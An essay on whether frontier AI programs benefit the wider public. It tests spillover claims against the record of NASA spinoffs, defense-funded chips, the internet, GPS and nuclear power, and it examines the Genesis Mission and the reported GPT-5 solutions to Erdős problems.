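# Do Frontier AI Programs Benefit the Wider Public? Testing Spillover Claims Against the Record of Space and Defense Research

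## What counts as a spillover and what is claimed for frontier AI

A frontier AI program is a private or public effort to build the most capable general AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run the best-known ones, and some American advisers have called for a national one. Backers often argue that these programs will benefit people far beyond the builders and their customers. They cite two government programs as precedents: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the moon in 1969. Economists call such effects spillovers, meaning benefits or harms to people who neither run a program nor pay for or sell its output.

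### What backers have claimed

The best-known proposal for a national program is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, and all 12 members voted for the report. Their first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". They asked for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and for a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that puts defense orders ahead of commercial ones. The commission gave no specific investment strategies, according to the Reuters article *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*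 (Martina and Tong, 2024). When Axios (2025) later asked one commissioner, Michael Kuiken, what the project would entail, he also mentioned Apollo. The stated goal is American leadership in AGI, and readers have to infer any benefit to the civilian public.

Chessen and Martell (2025) make the public-benefit case openly in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They think the commission picked the wrong precedent, because the Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single use, whereas Apollo was public and civilian-led and developed technologies with both civilian and military uses. By their figures, each program cost about 0.4 percent of US output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. They credit Apollo with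 "numerous technological spin-offs" and the beginnings of the commercial launch industry, but do not estimate the value of either. They also mention Apollo's scholarships, one of which helped Martell's mother earn a mathematics degree in 1962.

Their AGI program would pay for AI education, advisers for small businesses on the model of agricultural extension offices, personalized teaching and better delivery of health care. They reason that AGI will be a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that people use and improve across most industries. On that view, a country gains most by spreading the technology widely, not just by inventing it first. This is a good argument for spreading AI but a weaker one for building the most capable model, because advisers to small businesses could do much of their work with existing models.

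The companies put the claim more broadly. OpenAI's mission, according to its charter, is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It is hard to think of evidence that would count against either statement as worded.

### The Genesis Mission after one year

The federal government already has a large AI program with public aims. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, in the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). He called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The promised benefits were faster discovery, stronger national security, energy dominance, a more productive workforce and a higher return on public research money. The target that people usually quote,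 to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", comes from a Department of Energy press release, not the order. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) quoted the release the next day.

Measuring a doubling of research productivity requires a baseline and a unit. In *The Genesis Mission*, Navin Girishankar and Chris Borges of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explain why the administration chose productivity as its target. Research spending and the number of researchers have been rising faster than breakthroughs and productivity growth, so each unit of effort appears to yield less. They also say that how to define and track research output is still an open question. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs the mission, has offered more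 concrete goals. He told Axios, in *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), that he wanted error-free quantum computers by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that his list of ways to grade progress included creating frontier models tailored to science. But such models are tools, and counting them would not show that science had become more productive.

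The order came with no money attached, and the funding since then is a mixture of awards, pledges and requests:

- **Research awards.** In July 2026 the Energy Department selected 278 projects under a $293 million call, as it announced in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. Selection opened negotiations and did not yet commit the department to pay. In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, on subjects from fusion to enzyme design, and in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) it put the first-year total at 297 projects.
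- **Other agencies.** About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, in a period when total federal research funding is due to fall. Much of it therefore looks like a change in what existing research budgets are for.
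- **Companies.** Eleven firms pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Nvidia's share is $1 billion and OpenAI's $200 million, and Anthropic is also contributing. Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, describes the companies as contributing in the hope of future revenue.
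- **Congress.** Both chambers turned down a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work, as Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported on November 23, with the final budget still unsettled.

The mission had also unveiled its platform, which joins federal supercomputers, datasets and AI models, and had gathered about 70 organizations into a consortium. Gil said the work was going well but that funding limited its scale. He also rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). These achievements are all inputs, such as money, partners and equipment, and none measures how much more science the country gets for its money. But the order requires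 a yearly report covering "measurable scientific advances", publications and prototypes, and the first was due on November 24, 2026.

Genesis is also only partly a frontier AI program. It trains some scientific models, but its main task is to put AI to use in laboratories, often with models that companies supply. If it doubled scientific productivity, that would be strong evidence that AI helps science, but it would not show that the help depended on having the most capable models.

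### An objection to the precedents

Some critics reject the comparison with Apollo and the Manhattan Project altogether, including Susannah Glickman, who teaches at Stony Brook University, and Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who direct AI Now, an independent research institute. These three argue that AI companies use the two programs to make any restraint on corporate power look unpatriotic, and so to win unconditional government support for building more infrastructure. They also argue that past support for national monopolies made some people very rich but did not reliably produce competitiveness, lasting jobs or higher wages.

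This objection concerns who ends up with the gains, so one can hold it and still accept everything Chessen and Martell believe about Apollo's spinoffs. Apollo had private contractors too, but NASA set the goal, bought the output and owned the result. A company that builds a frontier model with public help usually keeps the model and sells access to it. The objection leaves open whether outsiders benefit, but it means the total benefit could be large while the public benefit is small. A claim about "society" or "the economy" can hide that difference.

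### Five kinds of benefit

Backers tend to conflate five things, which an invented example helps to separate. Suppose a space agency pays a company $10 million to develop a water purifier for a crewed capsule, and the purifier works. The company then adapts it for households and sells 100,000 at $50 each to people who would have paid $70 on average. Meanwhile, a maker of hospital filters reads the published design of the purifier's membrane and saves $3 million on its own research.

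| Kind of benefit | In the example | Is it a spillover? |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the mission | The crew has clean water | No. The agency paid for exactly this |
| Spending and jobs | $10 million in wages, parts and profit | Mostly no. Some reaches bystanders if workers would otherwise have been idle |
| Spinoffs | $5 million in household sales | Not in itself. Buyers pay and the company earns |
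| Knowledge spillovers | The filter maker saves $3 million | Yes |
| Gains to users | Households gain $20 each, $2 million in all | No. The gain is real, but it goes to paying customers |

A promoter could claim $20 million of benefits from a $10 million program by choosing which amounts to add. Only the filter maker's $3 million is clearly a spillover. The $10 million contract is the program's cost, which the promoter also counts as a benefit. Households paid the $5 million in sales, so the gain from those sales is the company's profit plus the extra $2 million that households would have been willing to pay.

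A spinoff is a civilian product derived from technology developed for another mission. It does not always produce a spillover, though people often use the word as if it meant one. A company can sell many household purifiers, for example, while outsiders get nothing. Some spinoffs do produce spillovers. If cleaner water in one house kept an infection from the house next door, the neighbors would benefit without buying anything. A knowledge spillover is a narrower kind of spillover, in which outsiders learn or reuse something the program discovered without paying its full value.

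Jobs are harder to classify, because their value depends on what would have happened without the program. If the purifier engineers would otherwise have designed medical pumps for similar pay, the program moved them from one useful job to another. If the contract went to a town with high unemployment, some of the wages and some of the extra trade at local shops are a true gain. The same test applies to the membrane. If a university would have published an equivalent design a year later, the program deserves credit only for making the design available a year earlier.

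Harms also count as spillovers. If the purifier factory polluted a river, the damage to people downstream would be a negative spillover.

Free products blur the line between users and outsiders. Someone with a free chatbot account pays nothing but is still a user. It makes most sense to count that person's benefit as a gain to users, because the company chose to supply the service and can withdraw it or start charging for it. The company cannot do the same to a researcher who builds on a training method it has published.

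Under this sorting, the commission's proposal is about achieving a mission. Chessen and Martell's teaching and health care tools would mainly benefit their users, while the scholarships might create knowledge spillovers as trained people moved to other employers. Genesis is a mixed case because faster science is its mission, but published scientific results are also the standard example of knowledge that outsiders can use for free.

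### Why economists expect research to spill over

Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow set out the basis for this expectation around 1960. Many firms can use the same idea at once, and it is hard for the inventor to keep others from using it. Rivals can read papers and patents, take products apart or hire the people who made them. The inventor therefore collects only part of what the invention is worth.

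Take a research project that costs *c*, earns the firm *b* and gives outsiders a further *s*. Society gains whenever *b* + *s* is greater than *c*, but the firm looks only at *b*. It will turn down every project for which

*b* < *c* < *b* + *s*.

Suppose the membrane research would cost the company $4 million, earn it $3 million in profit, and save outsiders $3 million. The company would turn the project down because it would lose $1 million, even though the research is worth $6 million in total. Firms as a group therefore do too little research, and a government can improve matters by paying for some of it.

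The argument is sound, but it only explains why research in general tends to have value for outsiders, not how large *s* is for a particular program. It also assumes that knowledge can reach outsiders, which classification or trade secrecy may prevent. And when a firm expects *b* to exceed *c*, it will do the research without help, so public money may add few spillovers even where spillovers are large. The companies that contribute to Genesis in the hope of later revenue are presumably making a calculation of this kind. Competition can even cause overinvestment, because firms pursuing the same result each count their rivals' lost profits as their own gain and may together spend more than the result is worth.

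The theory gives a reason to look for spillovers from frontier AI, but it does not show how large they are or that the next, more expensive model needs a subsidy.

### By-products and products

Apollo and frontier AI have different customers, which affects every later comparison. NASA was the customer for Apollo, and whatever reached the civilian economy, including the effects on industry that economists have since tried to measure, was a by-product of work done for another purpose. AI companies sell their main product to civilians, so a person who uses a model to draft a contract or debug a program is getting what the company set out to make.

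Frontier AI can do a great deal of good without producing a single spinoff, so critics cannot treat a lack of spinoffs as proof that it has no public benefit. Its largest benefit may turn out to be consumer surplus, the value that users receive beyond the price they pay. But backers who claim that AI research also helps people who never use AI cannot prove it by citing a chatbot's popularity or evidence that Apollo's rocket research helped firms with no interest in rockets.

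The commercial market also changes what would happen without a given program. No private company of the 1960s would have gone to the moon without NASA, but if any one AI company were absent, several rivals would probably sell something similar within months. The benefits of AI in general therefore can't automatically be credited to one program or to the next, larger model. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, further complicate attribution because they let outsiders benefit from work they did not pay for. Bennet (2026) reported in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* that the Energy Department has begun planning such models under Genesis.

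Anyone who claims that a program benefits the wider public should be able to answer the following questions, the last three of which apply to AI in particular:

1. Who receives the benefit, and which of the five kinds is it?
2. Did the program invent the product, or only use it and make it famous?
3. If the technology would have come anyway, how much earlier did it arrive?
4. What does the headline ratio of benefits to costs include?
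5. How did places and industries close to the program fare against similar ones that were not?
6. What has research with a military purpose returned to the rest of the economy?
7. How much is left after subtracting displaced research, other uses of the money and harm to outsiders?
8. Can the knowledge leave the program?
9. Is AI speeding up science, or only parts of the work of scientists?
10. Do data centers bring lasting jobs and growth to the places around them?
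11. How much do users gain, and how much of that gain depends on the newest models?

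## Checking who invented the product: Tang, Teflon and Velcro

A program deserves credit for a product only if it helped to create it. To check, one compares the date of the invention with the start of the program, finds out who paid for the work, and then decides whether the program invented, improved, bought or merely publicized the product. A program that improved a product gets credit for the improvement, not for everything the product does. A large order can keep a young product alive, which has some value, but it doesn't make the buyer the inventor.

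### Six products associated with NASA

Congress created NASA in 1958, and some of the products people most often credit to it are older. On a web page about common myths, NASA denies credit for all six products below.

| Product | Who made it first | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| Tang | General Foods, 1957 | Bought it for astronauts and so made it famous |
| Teflon | DuPont, 1938 | Used it in heat shields and space suits |
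| Velcro | A Swiss engineer, 1940s | Used it to anchor equipment in zero gravity |
| Cordless power tools | Black & Decker, 1961 | Had special models made for space |
| Smoke detector | Others, before NASA's version | Made one with adjustable sensitivity |
| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) | Researchers outside NASA | Contributed image processing |

Neither NASA nor the Manhattan Project, the other favorite precedent for frontier AI, invented Teflon. DuPont's chemists discovered it by accident while studying refrigerants, and Invention & Technology's *Nasa Spinoffs* (2008) notes that the Manhattan Project used it during the war. NASA's spinoff was a fabric of woven glass fiber coated with Teflon, which it developed later because it needed a strong, nonflammable material for Apollo space suits. According to Bandari (2019), in *Giant Leaps in Innovation*, 140 structures around the world have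 roofs made of this fabric, including a stadium in Qatar.

NASA can fairly claim some credit for the Dustbuster, a handheld vacuum cleaner, but not for cordless tools in general. Black & Decker already sold cordless tools when the aerospace company Martin Marietta hired it in the mid-1960s to design tools for NASA. These included a wrench for the Gemini flights that could turn a bolt without spinning the astronaut, and a drill for taking rock samples from the moon. For the drill, Black & Decker worked out how to make a motor use battery power more efficiently. Bandari reports that the company built on this design for later products, including the Dustbuster.

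NASA developed an improved smoke detector for Skylab, the first American space station. Honeywell sold it to households that wanted fewer false alarms from cooking, but it is no longer on the market. NASA's contribution to MRI is harder to judge. Its Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed digital image processing in the mid-1960s to enhance pictures of the moon, and doctors later used such processing on images of organs. NASA says only that MRI techniques have incorporated "elements of NASA technology", which could describe a large contribution or a very small one.

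Memory foam did come from NASA, which paid for its development to make airplane seats more comfortable and safer in a crash. Manufacturers later used the foam in mattresses and football helmets. Sources give different dates for its invention (1966 in Wall's *Space Tech in Everyday Life*, 1968 in *Invention & Technology* and the 1970s according to NASA), but all of them credit NASA. However, the foam came out of the agency's aviation research, so it is wrong to cite it as a benefit of going to the moon.

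### How the myths arose

Tang sold poorly until February 1962, when John Glenn, the first American to orbit the Earth, drank it on his flight. NASA had wanted a convenient drink it could buy off the shelf, and the broadcast called it only "orange drink", according to Discover's *No, NASA Didn't Invent Tang*. General Foods advertised Tang as "Chosen for the Gemini Astronauts" in *Life* magazine on May 6, 1966, according to The Henry Ford's museum record, *Advertisement for Tang, "Chosen for the Gemini Astronauts," 1966*. The brand then sponsored television coverage of Apollo 8, and in 1969 it adopted the campaign slogan "For Spacemen and Earth Families". The astronaut Jim Lovell still appeared in its commercials in 1976. The slogans did not say that NASA had invented Tang, but people who saw the drink next to astronauts for a decade could easily come to think so.

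NASA had its own reasons not to correct them. Its budget peaked in 1965 and then fell steeply, and the public wanted to know what it was getting for the money. Herman Gilmore, a NASA employee, wrote *Selected Technical Spin-offs from the Space Program* (1970) for the Air War College, a school for senior officers. He complained that the "man on the street" did not see the practical benefits, and listed many of them, from heart monitors for ambulances to grooved highways. He also reasoned that because Benjamin Franklin's kite and key had eventually returned billions of dollars, space research might be expected to multiply its cost in the same way, but that reasoning could be used to defend any expense.

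Ed Buckbee, a former NASA public affairs officer, recalled that in the 1960s NASA sometimes got credit for things it had only used. He told a reporter for a 2007 Sun Journal article that the agency wanted to keep Apollo money coming and did not try hard to separate fact from fiction. But he did not believe NASA had ever claimed to have invented Tang.

Isabelle Taft's *The NASA You Never Hear About*, in The American Scholar, describes how the House science committee pressed NASA after Apollo to do more to publicize the everyday uses of its research. Representative Bob Casey told the agency's leaders to get into problems "such as waste treatment". The first issue of NASA's annual *Spinoff*, published in 1976, had 56 items, including a sewage plant based on Jet Propulsion Laboratory technology. *Spinoff* grew out of two plainer reports that NASA prepared in 1973 and 1974 with congressional budget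 hearings in mind. An official named Edward Gray wrote in the first issue's foreword that technology transfer had "more than paid for" space exploration. Decades later Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, told Taft that the agency produces the book "really for the Hill", meaning Congress.

The 1958 law that created NASA also required it to spread its results, so it would be unfair to call this only publicity. NASA's technology transfer program patents inventions, licenses them to companies and gives away software. During the pandemic, for example, engineers designed a ventilator with fewer than 100 parts, and NASA licensed it to 36 companies for free.

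By 2007, NASA's *Spinoff Frequently Asked Questions* had also rejected the best-known myths, which credit the agency with inventing Tang, Teflon, Velcro and cordless tools. Daniel Lockney, who runs NASA's transfer program, said "I don't take credit for Tang, Teflon, or Velcro" in the agency's podcast episode *There's More Space in Your Life Than You Think* (2026). Earlier in the episode, however, the host had listed cordless power tools among the "NASA inventions" that listeners might have at home.

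### Why a list of real spinoffs proves little

*Spinoff* had published nearly 2,000 stories by 2019. Even if all of them were genuine, they would show only that space research can lead to useful products, not that it is a good way to get them.

One problem is that the writers look for companies that have succeeded with NASA technology. NASA staff report more than 1,500 new inventions a year, and the book has featured about 45 of them. Most of the others presumably came to little outside NASA, but readers can't confirm that from the book. It also misses some successes. Lockney told Wall that the book has limited room, and the writers learned only in 2016 that NASA had helped John Deere develop self-driving tractors more than a decade earlier.

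Even a correct entry on a list of successes can go out of date, and it can later become valid again for a different reason. NASA created inflatable suits to stop astronauts from blacking out, and the military used them in Vietnam to keep wounded soldiers alive. They became standard equipment in American ambulances. Studies in the 1990s raised concerns that the suits restricted breathing and damaged tissue, and by 2000 medical guidance no longer recommended them for ambulance crews. A few years later, doctors tried a non-inflatable version on women who were bleeding heavily after childbirth. It cut blood loss by more than half in a study in Egypt and Nigeria, and health workers now use it in at least 36 countries, as The American Scholar reports.

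NASA also defines spinoffs generously. According to Texas State EPDC's *NASA's History of Spinoff Tech*, the agency includes products that its staff or facilities significantly helped to test, and businesses that former employees started with skills they learned there. Knowledge does spread when people take their skills to a new employer, but a company founded by a former NASA engineer is not a NASA invention, and a total that counts both is hard to interpret.

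The list's worst omission is cost. Two thousand products would be a good return on $1 billion and a poor one on $1 trillion, but the list would look the same either way. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who wanted more space exploration, objected in 1985 that developing a household appliance directly costs much less than sending people to the moon. Lockney agrees. He told Taft that building a spaceship to get a heart device "was inefficient", and he told Wall that spinoffs are "the sauce on the plate" and not the main course. He also avoids claiming totals, because NASA often supplies one component of a product that a company designs and sells, and he sees no way to calculate NASA's share of the success.

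Bridenstine was less careful when he told a congressional hearing in 2018 that NASA's budget "always returns far more than the investment" and that he could give "example after example". No number of examples can establish that, because doing so requires comparing all the benefits with all the costs.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The same check works for discoveries credited to AI. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which of them are open. In October 2025 Mark Sellke of OpenAI announced that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to 10 problems "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that it had solved 10 "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on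 his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that already contained one. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, quotes the reply of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: "This is embarrassing." Weil deleted the post and said that he had misunderstood Sellke's, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*. AI has since solved major open problems, however. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, lists an OpenAI model's disproof in May 2026 of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released in computer-checkable form that November.

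Checking when the problems were solved would have prevented the mistake. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI researchers wrote with outside scientists, gave the details a month later. Problem 1043, for instance, concerns the shapes that certain polynomials define. The mathematician Pommerenke had settled it in 1961 in a brief comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind that comment was in an earlier paper in German. Even a published review of the 1961 paper had missed the result. GPT-5's contribution was to find Pommerenke's solution and translate the German proofs so that the researchers could check them.

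Finding earlier results in the literature is useful. Mehtaab Sawhney, one of the researchers, had spent time as a graduate student on an Erdős problem that another mathematician had solved in 1976. If better searching prevents such wasted effort, the public gets more from research it has already paid for. Bloom praised GPT-5's ability to search the literature in the same reply in which he corrected Weil.

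Tang's jar carried its maker's name, but a chatbot may present someone else's proof without naming the source, which can make the idea harder to trace. Bubeck and colleagues describe how two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong attempts, it gave them an elegant proof of half the answer, and they completed the other half themselves. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the full answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was the same as his. When they asked again in a new conversation, a version of the model named Alon's paper.

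Mathematicians now routinely look for earlier solutions. In January 2026 an AI system solved Erdős Problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how a volunteer who had often found older solutions to problems credited to AI searched for one and found none. An AI model proved Problem 397 the same month, but the problem turned out to have been on a 2012 test to choose China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Liu.

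Such cases are common enough to change the totals. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system went through 700 problems marked "Open" on Bloom's site and human experts evaluated the results. The project settled the status of 13 problems. Five of the solutions appeared to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature.

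## Estimating how much earlier a technology arrived

A program can contribute a lot to a technology it did not invent. Early versions of a new technology often work badly and cost too much, and for much of the twentieth century American military and space agencies paid for them anyway. The strongest historical case for spillovers rests on those payments, but it does not establish how long everyone else would have waited for the technologies without them.

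### The case for military and space spending

In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), the economist Vernon Ruttan examined six industries he regarded as general-purpose technologies: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space. He found that defense money had played a large part in all of them. He had paid little attention to the military's role in his earlier work on technology, though he later admitted that it was "sitting there in plain sight".

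Some of his examples are very strong. The Army paid for ENIAC, the first all-purpose electronic digital computer, which its builders completed in 1946. Boeing considered building a jet airliner in the late 1940s but doubted that early sales would cover its development cost. It solved the problem by winning an Air Force contract for a jet tanker, and the airliner became the Boeing 707.

Ruttan's explanation is that most general-purpose technologies need decades of support before they become profitable. Few private investors will wait even ten years, and much of the eventual gain goes to other firms. A military that badly needs better equipment will pay for it sooner. He therefore doubted that private companies would produce the next general-purpose technologies without substantial public help. Frontier AI is at least a partial counterexample, since companies now pay for most of it. But Ruttan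 also noted that the Defense Department's research agency had supported work on AI since the early 1960s.

The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* that governments have taken many of the risks that people credit private companies with taking. She relies on Ruttan, who she says showed that large, long-term government investment was "the engine behind almost every" general-purpose technology of the last century (quoted in Nintil's *Is war necessary for economic growth?*).

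"Engine" could mean that the technology would not exist without the government, or that it would have come later. An article in The Conversation for the fiftieth anniversary of the first moon landing makes the first, stronger claim, listing products that "may never have seen the light of day" without NASA's help and promotion. Ruttan is more careful, at least about jets. He writes that airlines would have moved to them "much more slowly" without military support.

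It is usually safer to assume that a technology would have arrived later without the program, rather than never. Several people often work on the same problem at once, and a need pressing enough to attract one customer will generally attract others in time. The program then gets credit only for the time it saved, as with the water purifier's membrane.

### Who paid for integrated circuits

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines transistors and other electronic parts in one piece of semiconductor material. Before chips, manufacturers had to wire separate parts together, and the connections often failed. These failures mattered to the Air Force because its B-58 bomber had 12 times as many active electronic components as the World War II B-17.

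In the 1950s, each of the three services backed a different solution. The Army spent $26 million on small modules assembled from separate parts. The Navy supported circuits made by depositing thin films on a base. The Air Force preferred "molecular electronics", in which a block of material would do the work of a whole circuit without containing recognizable parts. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) recounts that the integrated circuit did not fit into any of these programs. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958. He had no government funding, although he knew the government was interested. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor filed a patent in July 1959 for a version that could be mass-produced. Because two companies developed integrated circuits less than a year apart, the invention itself clearly did not depend on any one program.

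In a foreword to Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, written around 1965, General Bernard Schriever nevertheless attributed the "birth and explosive growth" of the chip to defense policy, his own command's management and a spirited response from industry. He was wrong about the chip's invention, but he had a good case for its later growth. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract soon after Kilby's demonstration, when few private customers were interested. Sales figures reproduced by Slomovic show that the government then became almost the only buyer. The economist John Tilton estimated federal purchases for the first three years.

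| Year | Total chip sales ($ million) | Federal purchases ($ million) | Federal share | Other buyers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

Two decisions started the large orders. In 1962 NASA announced that it would use chips in the prototype of the Apollo Guidance Computer, which would steer the spacecraft. The Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the Apollo computer used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each and was the largest user in the early years, but Minuteman had overtaken it by 1965.

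Apollo's share was probably smaller than people often think. According to a page on NASA's website, purchases by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which designed the computer, accounted for about 60 percent of the world's available chips by 1963. But 200,000 chips at those prices would have cost only $4 million to $6 million, and American sales in 1962 and 1963 together were $20 million. MIT may have bought most of the supply for a few months at the start, but probably not for long. From 1962 to 1965 the federal government spent $111 million on chips. Unless Apollo paid far more than the museum's prices, most of that money came from other programs, and missiles deserve a large part of the credit when the chip is cited as a benefit of going to the moon.

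### What the early orders did to the price

Manufacturers make several hundred identical chips at once on a thin wafer of silicon. Processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its chips work. Practice can raise the proportion that work, and large orders gave companies that practice. In an invented example, a wafer holds 300 chips and costs $600 to process. If 10 percent of the chips work, each good one costs $20. If 60 percent work, each costs $3.33.

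Federal agencies were also willing to pay high prices for the first units, which gave companies a reason to enter the business. Payments during the work supplied cash and reduced the risk. Military engineers gave detailed feedback on how the chips performed. The agencies also wanted a second company to be able to make each chip, which spread know-how between firms.

Chip prices fell quickly. Electronics World (1965) reported an average price of $20 in 1963 and projected $1 by 1970. Fairchild was already selling a simple logic chip for 99 cents in 1965, although a chip for a spacecraft presumably needed much more testing. Not all of the fall was due to the government, because companies were also improving their designs, and by 1967 private customers were buying more than half of the output, which gave manufacturers additional practice.

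Slomovic considers the view that federal involvement brought the microelectronics industry forward by "a few years" at best. On this view, the telephone system would probably have used transistors anyway, and computers would eventually have needed chips because they would have had too many parts to wire together reliably. But she also doubts that anyone can say clearly how much earlier the industry developed, because new uses led to better chips, which led to more new uses.

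IBM's behavior suggests that the delay could have been longer. It was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, and it decided against integrated circuits for its System/360 computers. Scientific Data Systems, a start-up, shipped a computer with chips in 1964, but IBM waited until 1969, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. By then federal orders had been helping to lower the price for seven years, and without them IBM might have waited longer. Three years seems a cautious estimate of the time saved, and six is plausible.

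Ruttan's account of the industry is less reliable. He writes that defense accounted for almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales in 1960, but the Commerce Department figures in Slomovic's paper give a federal share of 48 percent, the highest of any year from 1955 to 1977. He also writes, incorrectly, that System/360 used integrated circuits. In *Review article*, a reviewer for the Economics of Peace and Security Journal judged the book's research too casual to support its conclusions. Even with the figures corrected, the government was the main early customer for chips, but the errors are a reason not to accept his larger claims about economic growth without checking them.

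### The internet and GPS

The case for crediting defense spending is stronger for the internet, because the Defense Department paid for the first version and not just for early copies. In the late 1960s its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) set up a network called ARPANET to connect distant computers. It used packet switching, which breaks a message into small pieces and sends each by whatever route is free. A public demonstration in October 1972 convinced skeptics in the telephone and computer industries that the method could work commercially. Ruttan concludes that no other organization, public or private, was ready to provide the money and skill the network needed.

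Even if nobody else was ready to build such a network in 1970, someone might have been by 1980. Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory had come up with packet switching independently in the 1960s. The kind of network that would have come instead is harder to judge. A telephone company might have built one that it controlled and charged for by the minute. So many later businesses depended on an open network that a count of years saved could miss most of the difference. But ARPA does not deserve credit for everything that followed. The network took another quarter century to reach the general public, and Netscape, the browser that made it popular in 1994, drew on research at the University of Illinois.

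The Global Positioning System (GPS) is probably the best example of a technology that would have arrived much later without military funding. The Defense Department launched the first satellite in 1978 for military navigation and later opened the system to everyone. A private company would have struggled to finance dozens of satellites and to charge for a signal that anyone with a receiver can pick up. Russia, China and the European Union have since built worldwide systems of their own, all with public money. Without GPS, civilians would probably have had to wait for another government to build such a system. Europe's Galileo began service only in 2016, although Europe might well have moved faster if it had not already had GPS for free.

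### Nuclear power and the wrong kind of head start

A military customer can also change which version of a technology becomes the standard. In 1950 the US Navy decided to power its first nuclear submarine with a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool the fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for both military and civilian nuclear technology, then helped to build a civilian plant of the same general type at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Ruttan calls the plant a direct consequence of the Navy's choice. The electric utilities did little research of their own and, according to Ruttan, thought of a reactor as "just another way to boil water". In 1962 the country had seven prototype power plants of different designs, but within a few years the experiments had ended and two light-water designs, from Westinghouse and General Electric, had become the standard.

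The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this early lead may have locked the industry into an inferior design. Engineers learn from every reactor they build, so the design they have built most becomes cheaper and more dependable, and buyers prefer it even if another would have been better after the same amount of practice. A navy will pay a lot for a reactor compact enough to fit in a submarine, but a power station on land has plenty of room and has to compete with coal. Cowan thought that reactors cooled by gas or built around heavy water, a rarer form of water, might have turned out better if they had received similar support.

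Nobody can be sure how the alternatives to light-water reactors would have done, because they never got the same investment. They did get some, though. Canada built heavy-water reactors, and Britain built gas-cooled ones for decades before turning to light water. The choice of reactor also doesn't fully explain why American expansion stopped by the end of the 1970s, since opponents objected to nuclear power in general on safety, health and environmental grounds.

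Still, Cowan's argument exposes a weakness in counting only the years saved. If the Navy gave the country nuclear power five years early but left it with a worse reactor for fifty years, the country could be worse off overall. The calculation below assumes the technology would have arrived later in the same form.

### What three years are worth

A hypothetical technology arrives now and is worth $2 billion a year to the public for 20 years, until something better replaces it. A promoter who credits a program with all of that value can claim $40 billion. Economists discount future benefits because money received later is worth less today. At 5 percent a year, next year's $2 billion is worth $1.90 billion now, and the full 20 years of benefits are worth $24.9 billion.

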